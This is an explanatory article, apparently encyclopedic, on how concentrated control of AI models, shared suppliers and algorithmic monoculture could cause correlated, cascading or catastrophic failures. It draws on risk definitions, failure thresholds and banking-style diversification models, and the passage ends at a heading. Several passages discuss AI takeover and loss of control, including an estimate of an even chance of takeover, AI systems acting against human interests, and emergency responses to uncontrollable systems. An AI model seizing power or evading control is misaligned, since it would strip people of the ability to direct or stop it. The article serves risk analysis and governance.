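# Systemic and tail risk from concentrated control of advanced AI systems

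## What concentrated control of AI means, and the risk it is said to create

Control of AI is concentrated when very few people or organisations can decide how widely used AI systems behave, who may use them and whether they run. These systems are mostly general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and code and can then write, translate, analyse or program on request. A company trains such a model, runs it in data centres and sells access to hospitals, banks, ministries and software firms, which build their own products on it. Some of these products are agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps.

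Few companies can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Developing one already cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025, according to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Once a model is built, each further answer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. It can also use the data those customers generate to improve its next model. Some researchers and officials think the result is more than an ordinary problem of market power. They worry that so much now depends on so few decisions, models and machines that a single fault or bad decision could cause rare but catastrophic loss.

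### Three meanings of "centralised"

People who call AI centralised may mean that one body makes the decisions, that one model serves many users, or that several models depend on one supplier of chips or cloud computing. Writers conflate these because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Whoever can retrain a model, change its standing instructions, refuse it to a user or switch it off has power over the decisions made with it, even without owning it. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after a preview that it had limited to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. One government thus influenced who could use the separate models of two rival companies.

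What the power is over also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says that one must always specify who is in control and at what level. For example, a hospital may fully control which patients its doctors see first but have no control over the model that summarises the patients' records.

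Many people can use the same model without anyone controlling it. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A thousand firms can then run copies on their own computers, and every copy has the original's flaws. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, pointed out that there is no practical way to withdraw a model once it is public, whereas a developer can still withdraw one that it keeps on its own servers. But he also noted that more people can look for faults in a public model, and that a customised version may lack a flaw that the original has.

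Shared suppliers are harder to see. Suppose two companies each train a model with their own staff and data, and a bank buys access to both so that it has a backup. If both companies rent servers from the same cloud provider in the same region, a fault there can take both models offline at once, even though different companies control them. This is plausible because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market, according to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025.

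These problems need different remedies. Adding a second cloud provider protects the bank if a data centre fails, but not if the model has a flaw. Adding a second model helps with a flawed model, unless both have the same flaw. Neither measure changes who has the authority to order both companies to stop.

### The vocabulary of failure

Redundancy is spare or alternative capacity that can take over a function when the usual provider fails, like a car's spare tyre. Plural oversight means that several independent bodies can each inspect a system and block or stop a dangerous use of it. For example, a new restaurant may need approval from both a fire inspector and a health inspector, either of whom can keep it shut. Redundancy does not prevent dangerous use, so it cannot replace plural oversight.

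A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once because they share a flaw, supplier or input. Suppose each of two alarm clocks fails one night in a hundred. If their faults are unrelated, both fail on about one night in ten thousand. If they share a socket that goes dead one night in a hundred, both fail on about one night in a hundred.

In a cascade, by contrast, each failure causes or worsens the next. A car breaks down at a junction, the queue behind it blocks the junction before, and the jam spreads through the town. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which cause further power cuts.

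Tail risk is the risk of rare, extreme outcomes, which lie at the far end of a probability distribution. For a homeowner, an example is a fire that destroys the house, rather than a dripping tap. Losses are heavy-tailed when the largest events make up much of the total. Earthquake losses are heavy-tailed because one bad earthquake can do more damage than all the others in a century, whereas no single bicycle theft changes a city's yearly total much. An average taken over years without a major earthquake is therefore of little use to a planner.

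Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system disables much of the whole. A familiar example is a bank run, in which one bank fails and depositors at other banks rush to withdraw their money. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea through finance. Kaufman and Scott defined it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts, and after the 2008 crisis Schwarcz stressed the chain of losses that one event sets off.

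The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread along the value chain. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this test can miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure while catching a large one that hardly anybody depends on. Kolt and colleagues argue that the Act's definition largely ignores cascades. That seems too harsh, because their quotation of the definition omits the words about propagation, and a recital to the Act mentions an event that sets off "a chain reaction" across a city or a whole field of activity.

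Much of the literature follows the legal usage. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts the Act's definition and sorts the risks found in 86 documents into 13 categories, including environmental damage and discrimination. It concludes that systemic harms from AI tend to accumulate and are seldom sudden. This literature therefore gives less support to claims of sudden catastrophic loss than the shared term "systemic risk" suggests.

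### The claim in four steps

The argument from concentrated control to catastrophic loss is a chain, and evidence can test each link.

1. Shared control or shared components make failures coincide. Organisations that rely on one decision-maker, model or supplier fail at the same moment, where separate arrangements would have failed at different times. Researchers can check this against the timing of outages and against the mistakes that different models make on the same questions.
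2. Dependence turns coinciding failures into large losses. A thousand simultaneous outages matter little if the AI was drafting newsletters and a great deal if it was dispatching ambulances. The evidence here concerns what organisations use AI for, and how well they manage without it.
3. Missing backups prolong the losses. What counts is how long users take to switch to another model or to manual work, and whether the alternative has room for everybody who wants it on the same day.
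4. Missing outside oversight lets errors or abuse go unchecked. If nobody outside can inspect a system and stop it, a fault lasts until the operator notices it, and deliberate misuse lasts as long as the operator likes. The test is which outside bodies can in fact stop a model, and whether they have ever done so.

Even if failures coincide, the losses may not be large. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from AI systems that have few connections to other systems, so the size of any loss depends on how people install a model as well as on how many of them use it. The risk of abuse does not depend on the earlier steps in the argument, because a model that works perfectly and has ample spare capacity is just as useful to someone who means to misuse it, and perhaps more useful.

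### The claim in official and scholarly writing

In the intergovernmental series' interim edition of May 2024, Bengio, who chairs the series, argued that when critical sectors such as finance, cybersecurity and defence adopt the same few models, any flaw in those models could cause failures across all of the sectors at once. In one of his two scenarios, attackers flood a widely used API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, and public infrastructure that relies on the model stops working. In the other, several banks consult the same model, make similar choices and destabilise a market, even though nothing has broken and each bank may have had sensible advice.

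The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, gave the subject its own section and defined a single point of failure as a part of a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system. It found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures in AI, and no established method for modelling how one would spread through society. The remedies it listed, such as technical standards and audits, aim to make each model less likely to fail but do not reduce concentration. Helping smaller competitors grow is difficult because the dominant companies tend to buy them.

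The separate section was gone by February 2026. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, and single points of failure now appear among the institutional obstacles to managing AI. Nothing suggests that they thought the danger had receded. They observe that wider adoption has multiplied the potential points of failure, and that fixing a model after deployment is difficult because it disrupts the work of everyone who uses it.

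Models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways, a tendency that Bengio and colleagues call model convergence. Models that look independent may therefore share vulnerabilities. If so, buying a second model for redundancy gives less protection than it appears to.

All three editions argue mainly by explaining how harm could occur and describing hypothetical scenarios. The closest they come to an observed case is the demographic bias in image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which Bengio cited in 2024. None of their passages on single points of failure describes an actual outage or attack that spread from one sector to another through an AI model.

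Hacker and colleagues judge whether a risk is systemic by the scale of the harm, whether it is collective (more than the sum of individual injuries), whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. They then distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How trouble spreads | Example in Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations build on one model | Biased outputs from a leading language model reach hiring, lending and content moderation |
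| Several models | Separate models fail in step, for instance because they learned from similar data | Financial institutions behave alike and amplify market swings |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces what a model does | The chatbot Grok produces non-consensual intimate images at scale on X |
| Model and institution | Governments, courts, police or banks build a model into their procedures | Predictive policing repeats old biases in where officers go |

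The single-model level covers monoculture, where many organisations use the same or very similar models for the same kind of decision. A shared cloud provider fits under failures of several models, though the examples there concern shared data and design. The scheme has no level for a single body with authority over several companies' models, because it sorts failures by where AI connects to the rest of society, not by who can change or stop it.

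### Three kinds of harm

Loss of service is the simplest outcome. A model or its supplier stops operating, and the people who depend on it cannot work, as happened to users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Everybody notices at once, and good backups limit the damage. Chin and colleagues would count even this as a loss of control, because under their definition people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it.

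A second outcome is that the same error or compromise affects every copy of a model. The model keeps running, but it gives all its users the same wrong answer, or an attacker has found a weakness that works against every copy. This can go on much longer than an outage because nothing has visibly stopped. Kolt and colleagues note that one type of attack can work across many uses of a model, and also across different models with similar architectures. A backup model with the same weakness would not protect against such an attack.

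The most serious outcome is a lasting seizure of power, by people or by AI systems. Three of the risk categories that Uuk and colleagues drew from the literature relate to this outcome: the concentration of military, economic or political power in those who possess or control AI; AI systems that act against human interests; and social change that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Their review recorded the risks others had proposed and did not judge how plausible they were.

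Bengio named one possible form of seizure by people, in which a few companies or governments use general-purpose AI as a tool of manipulation and control. Seizure by AI systems is usually called loss of control, in a narrower sense than Chin and colleagues use. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel set the threshold for loss of control at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

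Estimates of how likely this is are still personal judgements. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that they will do better. His opinion carries weight because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but there are no past takeovers to check his estimate against. Spare capacity offers little protection if the person or machine that has seized power also controls the spare systems.

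## Which events would count as a planetary-scale shock

Researchers and governments have no agreed definition of a planetary-scale shock. A workable one is a sudden event that severely harms a large share of countries and people across several sectors at once, though "severely" and "a large share" are imprecise. Official bodies and scholars have defined several related terms, some in words and others by number of deaths or dollar amount. The choice of definition matters for AI because an incident that easily meets one can fall short of another by a factor of thousands.

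### Definitions in words

A 2011 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined a global shock as "a rapid onset event with severely disruptive consequences covering at least two continents", according to Marien's review, *OECD, Future Global Shocks*. The two-continent rule excludes national disasters, even those that need foreign help. The report's five candidates were pandemics, cyber attacks, financial crises, civil unrest and geomagnetic storms, according to The Star's *OECD warns of future unrest in the global economy* (2011). Marien regretted that the report left out huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons. The OECD also named the concentration of systems around a few hubs as a cause of global shocks and suggested diversifying those hubs or adding redundancy as part of the answer, which is much the same argument people now make about AI.

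*Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief by the United Nations Secretary-General, defines such shocks as events that severely disrupt life for a significant proportion of the world's population and have secondary effects in several sectors. The Secretary-General counted at least two since 2000: the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, in which food, energy and finance problems worsened one another. The cost-of-living crisis affected over a billion people, which suggests that an event can qualify if it affects roughly one person in eight.

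Governments changed the wording when they adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* in 2024. The event must now harm a significant proportion of countries as well as of people, and must require a response from the whole of government and society. An armed conflict does not count by itself, although its effects on several sectors might. Governments did not give the Secretary-General the standing authority he had sought to convene an "Emergency Platform" automatically after a large enough shock, which would have required a clear threshold. The Pact only requests him to consider ways of improving the response within his existing powers. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a UN team had prepared a short paper that included conceptual definitions by mid-2025, and consultation with member states was to follow.

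The U.S. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act* of 2022 is just as broad. As Pielke explains in *Global Existential Risks*, it covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and it reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used the same wording in the assessment that the Act required. Examples in a U.S. Senate bill include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Under that wording, an AI disaster could qualify whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

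### Definitions in numbers

According to Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at either roughly 10 million deaths or roughly $10 trillion in damage. Baum adds that the term refers to an event's size, not its likelihood, so a very improbable catastrophe can still be a substantial risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, used a much higher threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked participants about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people.

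Lawmakers concerned with AI have set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, counts a single incident as catastrophic if a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

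Ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure. The forecasters' threshold is another 80 times higher, or about 16 million times California's. In money, Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold is 10,000 times California's. An AI incident that did $100 billion in damage would be 100 times California's threshold, but it would have to be 100 times worse to count as a global catastrophe.

The gap between the legal and scholarly thresholds is reasonable because they serve different purposes. A law that makes companies prepare for dangerous incidents should apply well before the worst case, while scholars of global catastrophe want to separate the worst cases from ordinary disasters. But a "catastrophic risk" that a company reports under California's law is not necessarily a danger to the planet.

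The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for training computation but none for harm. The chain reaction described in its recital, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce, need only affect one city. A risk confined to Europe could therefore be "systemic" under the Act but fail the OECD's test for a global shock, which requires effects on at least two continents.

### Four tests

No single definition is sufficient. An earthquake that killed 10 million people in one country would meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold but not the OECD's. A week without flights on two continents might meet the OECD's but would come nowhere near 10 million deaths. Taken together, the definitions suggest four tests:

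1. Geographic reach: the event severely affects people on at least two continents and in a large share of countries.
2. Severity: it causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.
3. Spread across sectors: the harm appears in several sectors, for example in food and employment as well as banking.
4. Time to recover: the harm outlasts the event that set it off.

The definitions do not specify how long recovery must take. A year is a plausible minimum, because households, companies and governments can often bridge a shorter interruption with stockpiles and credit. A worldwide disaster can last longer than a national one that does the same damage per person because, as the OECD observed, countries that are all managing their own crises have little to lend their neighbours.

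Past events show how demanding the tests are. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2013 that the 2008 financial crisis cost the United States alone between several trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion in lost output. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, including deaths the pandemic caused indirectly. The best-documented large volcanic eruption is that of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, in 1815. *Climatic, environmental and human consequences of the largest known historic eruption* (Oppenheimer, 2003) estimates that it killed at least 71,000 people in the surrounding region.

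A large nuclear war has never happened, so estimates of its effects come from models. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much food would remain if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, and estimates that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia.

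| Event | Reach | Severity | Sectors | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Simultaneous worldwide collapse in confidence (NZ Herald) | Several trillion to over $10 trillion in lost US output | Banking, housing, trade, jobs | US employment regained its earlier level in 2014 | Probably passes, on money alone |
| COVID-19 | Every part of the globe (United Nations) | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years | Health, work, schooling, travel | WHO's emergency ran from January 2020 to May 2023 | Passes all four |
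| Tambora eruption, 1815 | Destruction in South-East Asia; a cold summer in Europe and North America in 1816 | At least 71,000 deaths in the region | Farming, food, public health | A few years | Fails on severity |
| US–Russian nuclear war (modelled) | Worldwide, through lost sunlight and harvests | Over 5 billion deaths | All | About a decade for the climate, unknown for societies | Passes all four |

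Tambora would not qualify even after adjusting for population. The world has about eight times as many people as in 1815, and eight times Tambora's 71,000 deaths is still well under a million. A larger eruption might qualify, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's book has a chapter on eruptions big enough to cause a "volcanic winter". Nuclear war would meet the UN's definition, even though that definition excludes armed conflict, because of its effects on food, health and trade.

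The 2008 crisis is the hardest to classify. It probably qualifies if we add other countries' losses to the American ones, but that depends on how economists estimate the growth that would have happened without the crisis. The Secretary-General did not name it among this century's complex global shocks, but he wrote that there had been "at least two", which does not rule it out.

### What an outage or a shared error would need

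A loss of AI service could meet the criterion for reach within minutes, since people on every continent use the same few models. The severity threshold of ten trillion dollars, about a month of world output, is much harder to meet. An outage that stopped a tenth of the world's output would have to last about ten months to cause that much loss. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disrupted organisations on several continents within hours, but its losses were far below this threshold.

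An outage could become a planetary-scale shock faster if it set off other failures. In September 2008 the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers led to what the NZ Herald called an instantaneous and simultaneous global collapse in confidence, which hit everything from new car sales in Brazil to share prices in Japan. Most of the loss came from how others reacted, not from the bank's own debts. An AI outage could do the same only if organisations depended on the model for essential services, such as payments, electricity or emergency care, and could not provide them by hand.

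An error shared by every copy of a model could pass the test of spread without any chain reaction, because hospitals, banks and ministries may all use the same model. Whether it also passed the test of severity would depend on how deadly it was and how soon somebody noticed. If a billion people consulted one model about their health, the error would have to cause one extra death per hundred users to reach 10 million deaths. Doctors and statisticians would probably notice an error that deadly before it had killed so many. A subtler error might go unnoticed for years, but its effects would build up slowly, as Uuk and colleagues expect of most systemic harms from AI, and would hardly count as a shock.

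A deliberate attack avoids this trade-off. Someone who had found a weakness shared by every copy could wait and exploit it everywhere on the same day. The attacker would still need the models to have access to something that can do great damage, so dependence, the second step of the argument from concentrated control, remains the limiting step.

### Seizing power without killing many people

If a few people or an AI system seized power permanently, there would be no recovery. But the seizure might not meet the severity criterion, since it could happen with few deaths and little physical damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction and irreversible collapse from "permanent human disempowerment", in which people might remain alive and even prosperous, but humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic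 way to regain it.

There is a good case for counting a worldwide dictatorship as a catastrophe. Researchers count deaths and dollars because they are convenient measures of harm to people's lives, but a dictatorship could do great harm that neither would capture. People who cannot remove their rulers also cannot stop the rulers' later mistakes and crimes, so the harm can grow for as long as the regime lasts. Despite using a numerical threshold, Bostrom and Cirkovic included totalitarianism among the gravest global risks, alongside nuclear war and biological weapons. The OECD likewise listed political revolutions with earthquakes and financial crises as extremely disruptive events.

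The severity test therefore needs a third way to pass: a large share of humanity loses the ability to choose, remove or overrule those who govern it, and has no realistic way to get that ability back. This goes beyond the numerical definitions. An event would still have to pass the test of reach. Even a complete coup in one country would fail that test unless the new rulers could also coerce other countries, perhaps by controlling AI systems that those countries' governments and armies depended on.

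One objection is that this stretches the word "shock". PreventionWeb's *Financial shock* defines its term as an unexpected disturbance, and the OECD requires a rapid onset. The UN's definition does not mention speed, but the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes such events as "sudden catastrophes". Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, write that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. If twenty years of growing dependence counts as a shock, critics could call almost any political trend a shock, and nobody could prove them wrong.

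That objection holds for gradual disempowerment, which may be just as harmful but needs another name and different evidence. It does not hold for a takeover that happens over days or weeks, because such an event, like a pandemic, can be dated even if most of the harm comes later.

Permanence is also a difficult criterion to apply, because nobody living through a seizure of power can observe that it will last forever. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws a more practical distinction between cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Observers can look for evidence of either by asking, for instance, whether people still have the authority to make the important decisions, another system to switch to, and institutions that could revise the arrangement. Gruetzemacher also points out that even an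 irreversible loss of control need not end in catastrophe, so permanence alone would not establish how severe an event is.

### Shocks from inside and outside AI

Some shocks would start in AI systems, such as a faulty update, an attack on a model or a takeover. Others, such as a geomagnetic storm, would start elsewhere and strike an economy that relies on a few AI providers. In 1859 an eruption on the Sun disrupted telegraph networks worldwide, and Marien's review cites some estimates as high as several trillion dollars for the damage from a storm of that size today. The danger has grown with the power grid, because long power lines act as antennas for the currents a storm induces. North America has nearly ten times the length of high-voltage line it had in the 1950s.

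If such a storm cut the power to several large data centres, AI services would fail along with much else. The harm due to concentrated AI is only the difference between the actual loss and the loss the same storm would have caused if many providers in different places had been running the models. Concentration would have made the disaster 1% worse if, for example, the storm did $5 trillion in damage and concentration added $50 billion. But the added harm could be decisive if relief agencies relied on one model to allocate food and had no other way to do it.

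Shocks that start outside AI may also combine with failures of AI systems. Marien reports that in 2011 many experts thought it "highly unlikely" that a single cyber attack could become a full global shock, but the OECD saw more danger in an attack that coincided with another disaster. By 2023 the Secretary-General's list of seven possible global shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace or to digital connectivity. The list had no separate entry for AI, but its last entry, for unforeseen risks, was broad enough to include it.

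A shock is harder to classify when it begins in an AI system but the emergency response does most of the damage. Gruetzemacher sets out three classes of response to a loss of control. In the mildest, operators monitor or isolate the system. In the next, governments shut down networks and deny the system computing power. In the most drastic, they shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Such a shutdown could pass all four tests even if the AI system itself had harmed nobody. It would still count as a shock that started in AI, because the authorities would have had no other reason to order it. Gruetzemacher wants governments to strengthen food and medicine supplies and power grids beforehand, because leaders who expect a shutdown to cause manageable harm are more likely to order one when they need to.

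## Mathematical models of shared and cascading failure

No AI failure has come near the thresholds for a planetary-scale shock, so researchers study the danger partly with mathematical models, mostly drawn from banking, the physics of networks and the economics of hiring. They can use these models to calculate how much damage would follow from a given amount of sharing, but they have to measure the actual amount of sharing separately.

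### A thousand services

Suppose that a thousand online services each fail on 1% of days, so that ten are down on an average day. If their faults are unrelated, the standard deviation of that number (its typical distance from the average) is about 3, and thirty or more would fail on the same day less than once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose all thousand services run on one AI model, which causes a tenth of each service's failures. The model breaks down on one day in 1,000, and every service fails that day. The other faults remain unrelated. The average is still ten failures a day, but about nine services fail on each of the other 999 days and all thousand fail on the day the model breaks down.

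The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

np(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ],

where n is the number of services, p is the chance that any one of them fails on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two. A correlation of 0 means that the failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. With unrelated faults the variance is 9.9. With the shared model ρ is about 0.1, the square bracket comes to about 100, and the variance rises to about 990. The standard deviation is then about 31, ten times what it was.

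Someone who compared the two arrangements over a single year would probably choose the shared model. In about seven years out of ten, the shared model never breaks down, and in those years the services have 10% fewer failures than they would with unrelated faults.

Spare capacity is also much less useful when the services share a model. If the thousand services jointly pay for enough standby capacity to replace 50 of them, that will almost always be enough when faults are unrelated. With the shared model, all thousand fail together about once every three years, leaving 950 without a replacement.

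### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that organisations can all end up worse off by sharing an algorithm, even without a breakdown or unexpected shock. This can happen even when the shared algorithm is better than what each organisation would use by itself, which is the usual defence of sharing.

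In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The firms' own evaluators make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

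A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A private evaluator produces the correct ranking half the time and a random one otherwise. The shared algorithm produces the correct ranking 53% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
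| Firm uses its own evaluator | 63.54 | 63.10 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.73 | 63.25 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 63.25. If both had kept their own evaluators, they would have got 63.54. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second, because it must take the runner-up on the shared list. Its own evaluator might have ranked first an excellent candidate whom the rival had overlooked.

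Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case exists for any level of private accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

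The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the private evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because that evaluator's opinion is independent. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each earns only what it would have earned by using its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. That is less than it would have earned if both had used private evaluators, because the rival's less accurate evaluator would have left better candidates behind. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms prefer to use it, but they are still worse off than before it existed.

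In the example, the loss from this paradox is only about half of one percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm is correct between about 52.6% and 54.2% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, Raghavan's co-author), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalised the model and proved that the firms' own choices always achieve at least half of the greatest total value possible. That limit applies to the quality of hiring, where the worst a firm can do is employ a poor candidate. It can't be relied on for a power station or a hospital, where one wrong decision can do far more harm than a good one can offset.

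### Which criticisms of monoculture matter for catastrophe

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines several objections, again mainly about hiring. The most common is that an applicant whom the algorithm rates poorly will be rejected everywhere. They reply that an applicant who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, and that the number of jobs is the same whether or not firms share an algorithm, so somebody has to be left without one either way.

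This is a good answer about jobs, but it does not apply to outages or dangerous errors, whose total number is not fixed. If a shared model misses a tumour in one hospital's scans, no patient elsewhere gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the reply depends on the fixed number of jobs. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, applicants would have better chances with several different algorithms. Safety checks usually work that way. Several different smoke alarms are more likely to detect a fire than several copies of one alarm, since only one has to go off.

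Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate decision-makers also make correlated errors. Recruiters tend to share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and firms train their algorithms on overlapping data. They use this to weaken the case for variety among decision-makers in hiring. The same correlation makes variety a weaker protection against catastrophe, because the backup may fail along with the original.

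Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when several models will misjudge the same case. If three models learn from separate data and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular case, the probability that all three misjudge it is only 0.1%. If they learn from the same data, the probability depends on the source of the error. Some errors come from random choices during training, so training again on the same data may produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors arise because the data contain no example of the case, so every model trained on them is likely to get it wrong.

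Rare cases are the most likely to be missing from training data. If a type of accident appears on average once in 10,000 records, a dataset of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and training a hundred models on that dataset would not change this. Reducing the chance to 1% would take about 46,000 records. Models trained on the same data are therefore most likely to err together in unusual emergencies, which is when a backup matters most.

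Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one system can combine many models. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and compared three arrangements: one shared estimate of each candidate's quality, a separate estimate for each firm, and one shared average of all the separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates with the shared average, did almost as well with separate estimates, and did worst with the single estimate. A combined system could therefore reduce wrong answers, but every user would still depend on whoever ran it, so it would not protect them from an outage or a seizure of control. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether combining many models is practical, since someone must pay to collect the data and build the models.

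Sharing a model also has a safety advantage. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. The same should hold for many safety faults, because inspectors have only one model to examine and a repair reaches everyone.

The objection they find most compelling is about learning. In their simulation, 1,000 people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop trying it, and then nobody discovers the mistake. This happened more often when everyone saw the same records than when separate groups kept their own. A medical model that wrongly rated a good treatment as poor could have the same effect, because doctors who followed it would stop using the treatment and so stop producing evidence that the rating was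 wrong. The harm would build too slowly to count as a shock, but it could persist even though everyone was trying to choose well.

### Safer firms and a more dangerous system

A bank that spreads its money over many investments is less likely to fail. But if every bank holds the same mix of investments, they will fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied this conflict between what is safest for each bank and what keeps the whole system stable.

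This example has two banks and two investments, again with invented figures. Each year, each investment has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing everything. The two investments' losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 40% of its money.

| Arrangement | Chance that a particular bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
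| Each bank holds a different investment | 10% | 1% |
| Each bank divides its money between both | 2.8% | 2.8% |

By dividing its money, each bank cuts its own risk by more than two thirds, but the chance that both fail nearly triples. Dividing the money is still better for society unless a double failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. That would be unlikely for two local lenders, but it could easily be true for two banks that together handled most of a country's payments.

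*Inefficient diversification* reaches a similar conclusion about banks that face costs when they have to liquidate their investments. Diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but can make joint failure more likely, and depositors who dislike risk may be worse off.

The same reasoning applies to backup models. A hospital with access to the two best AI models is safer than one with access to only the best. But if every hospital relies on the same two, anything that disables both models disables every hospital. To prevent that, a regulator would have to persuade some hospitals to use the third- or fourth-best model. Few would volunteer, because they would be accepting slightly worse service for the sake of everyone else.

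Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) found in *Diversification disasters* that the severity of the conflict between institutions' interests and society's depends critically on the distribution of losses. In their model, the best outcome for society involves less risk sharing than the institutions would choose for themselves, and a lower probability of massive collapses.

When losses have very heavy tails, diversifying can increase a firm's own risk of ruin. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. A firm that divides its money equally among n unrelated investments is exposed to n possible disasters instead of one, but each must be n times as bad, relative to the amount invested in it, to do the firm the same damage. For very large losses, these effects together multiply the risk by about n^(1−α). With ten investments, the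 chance of ruin falls to a tenth if α is 2, stays the same if α is 1, and roughly triples if α is 0.5.

Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, established the general result that diversification reduces risk when tails are moderately heavy and increases it when they are extremely heavy. The extreme case requires losses with no finite average. Real losses cannot strictly meet this condition, because the world contains only so much to lose, but they might follow the pattern up to some very high limit. If AI losses did, adding AI providers would not necessarily reduce risk, because ten companies that could each cause a loss too big for anyone to absorb would be ten possible sources of such a loss.

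### Two networks that depend on each other

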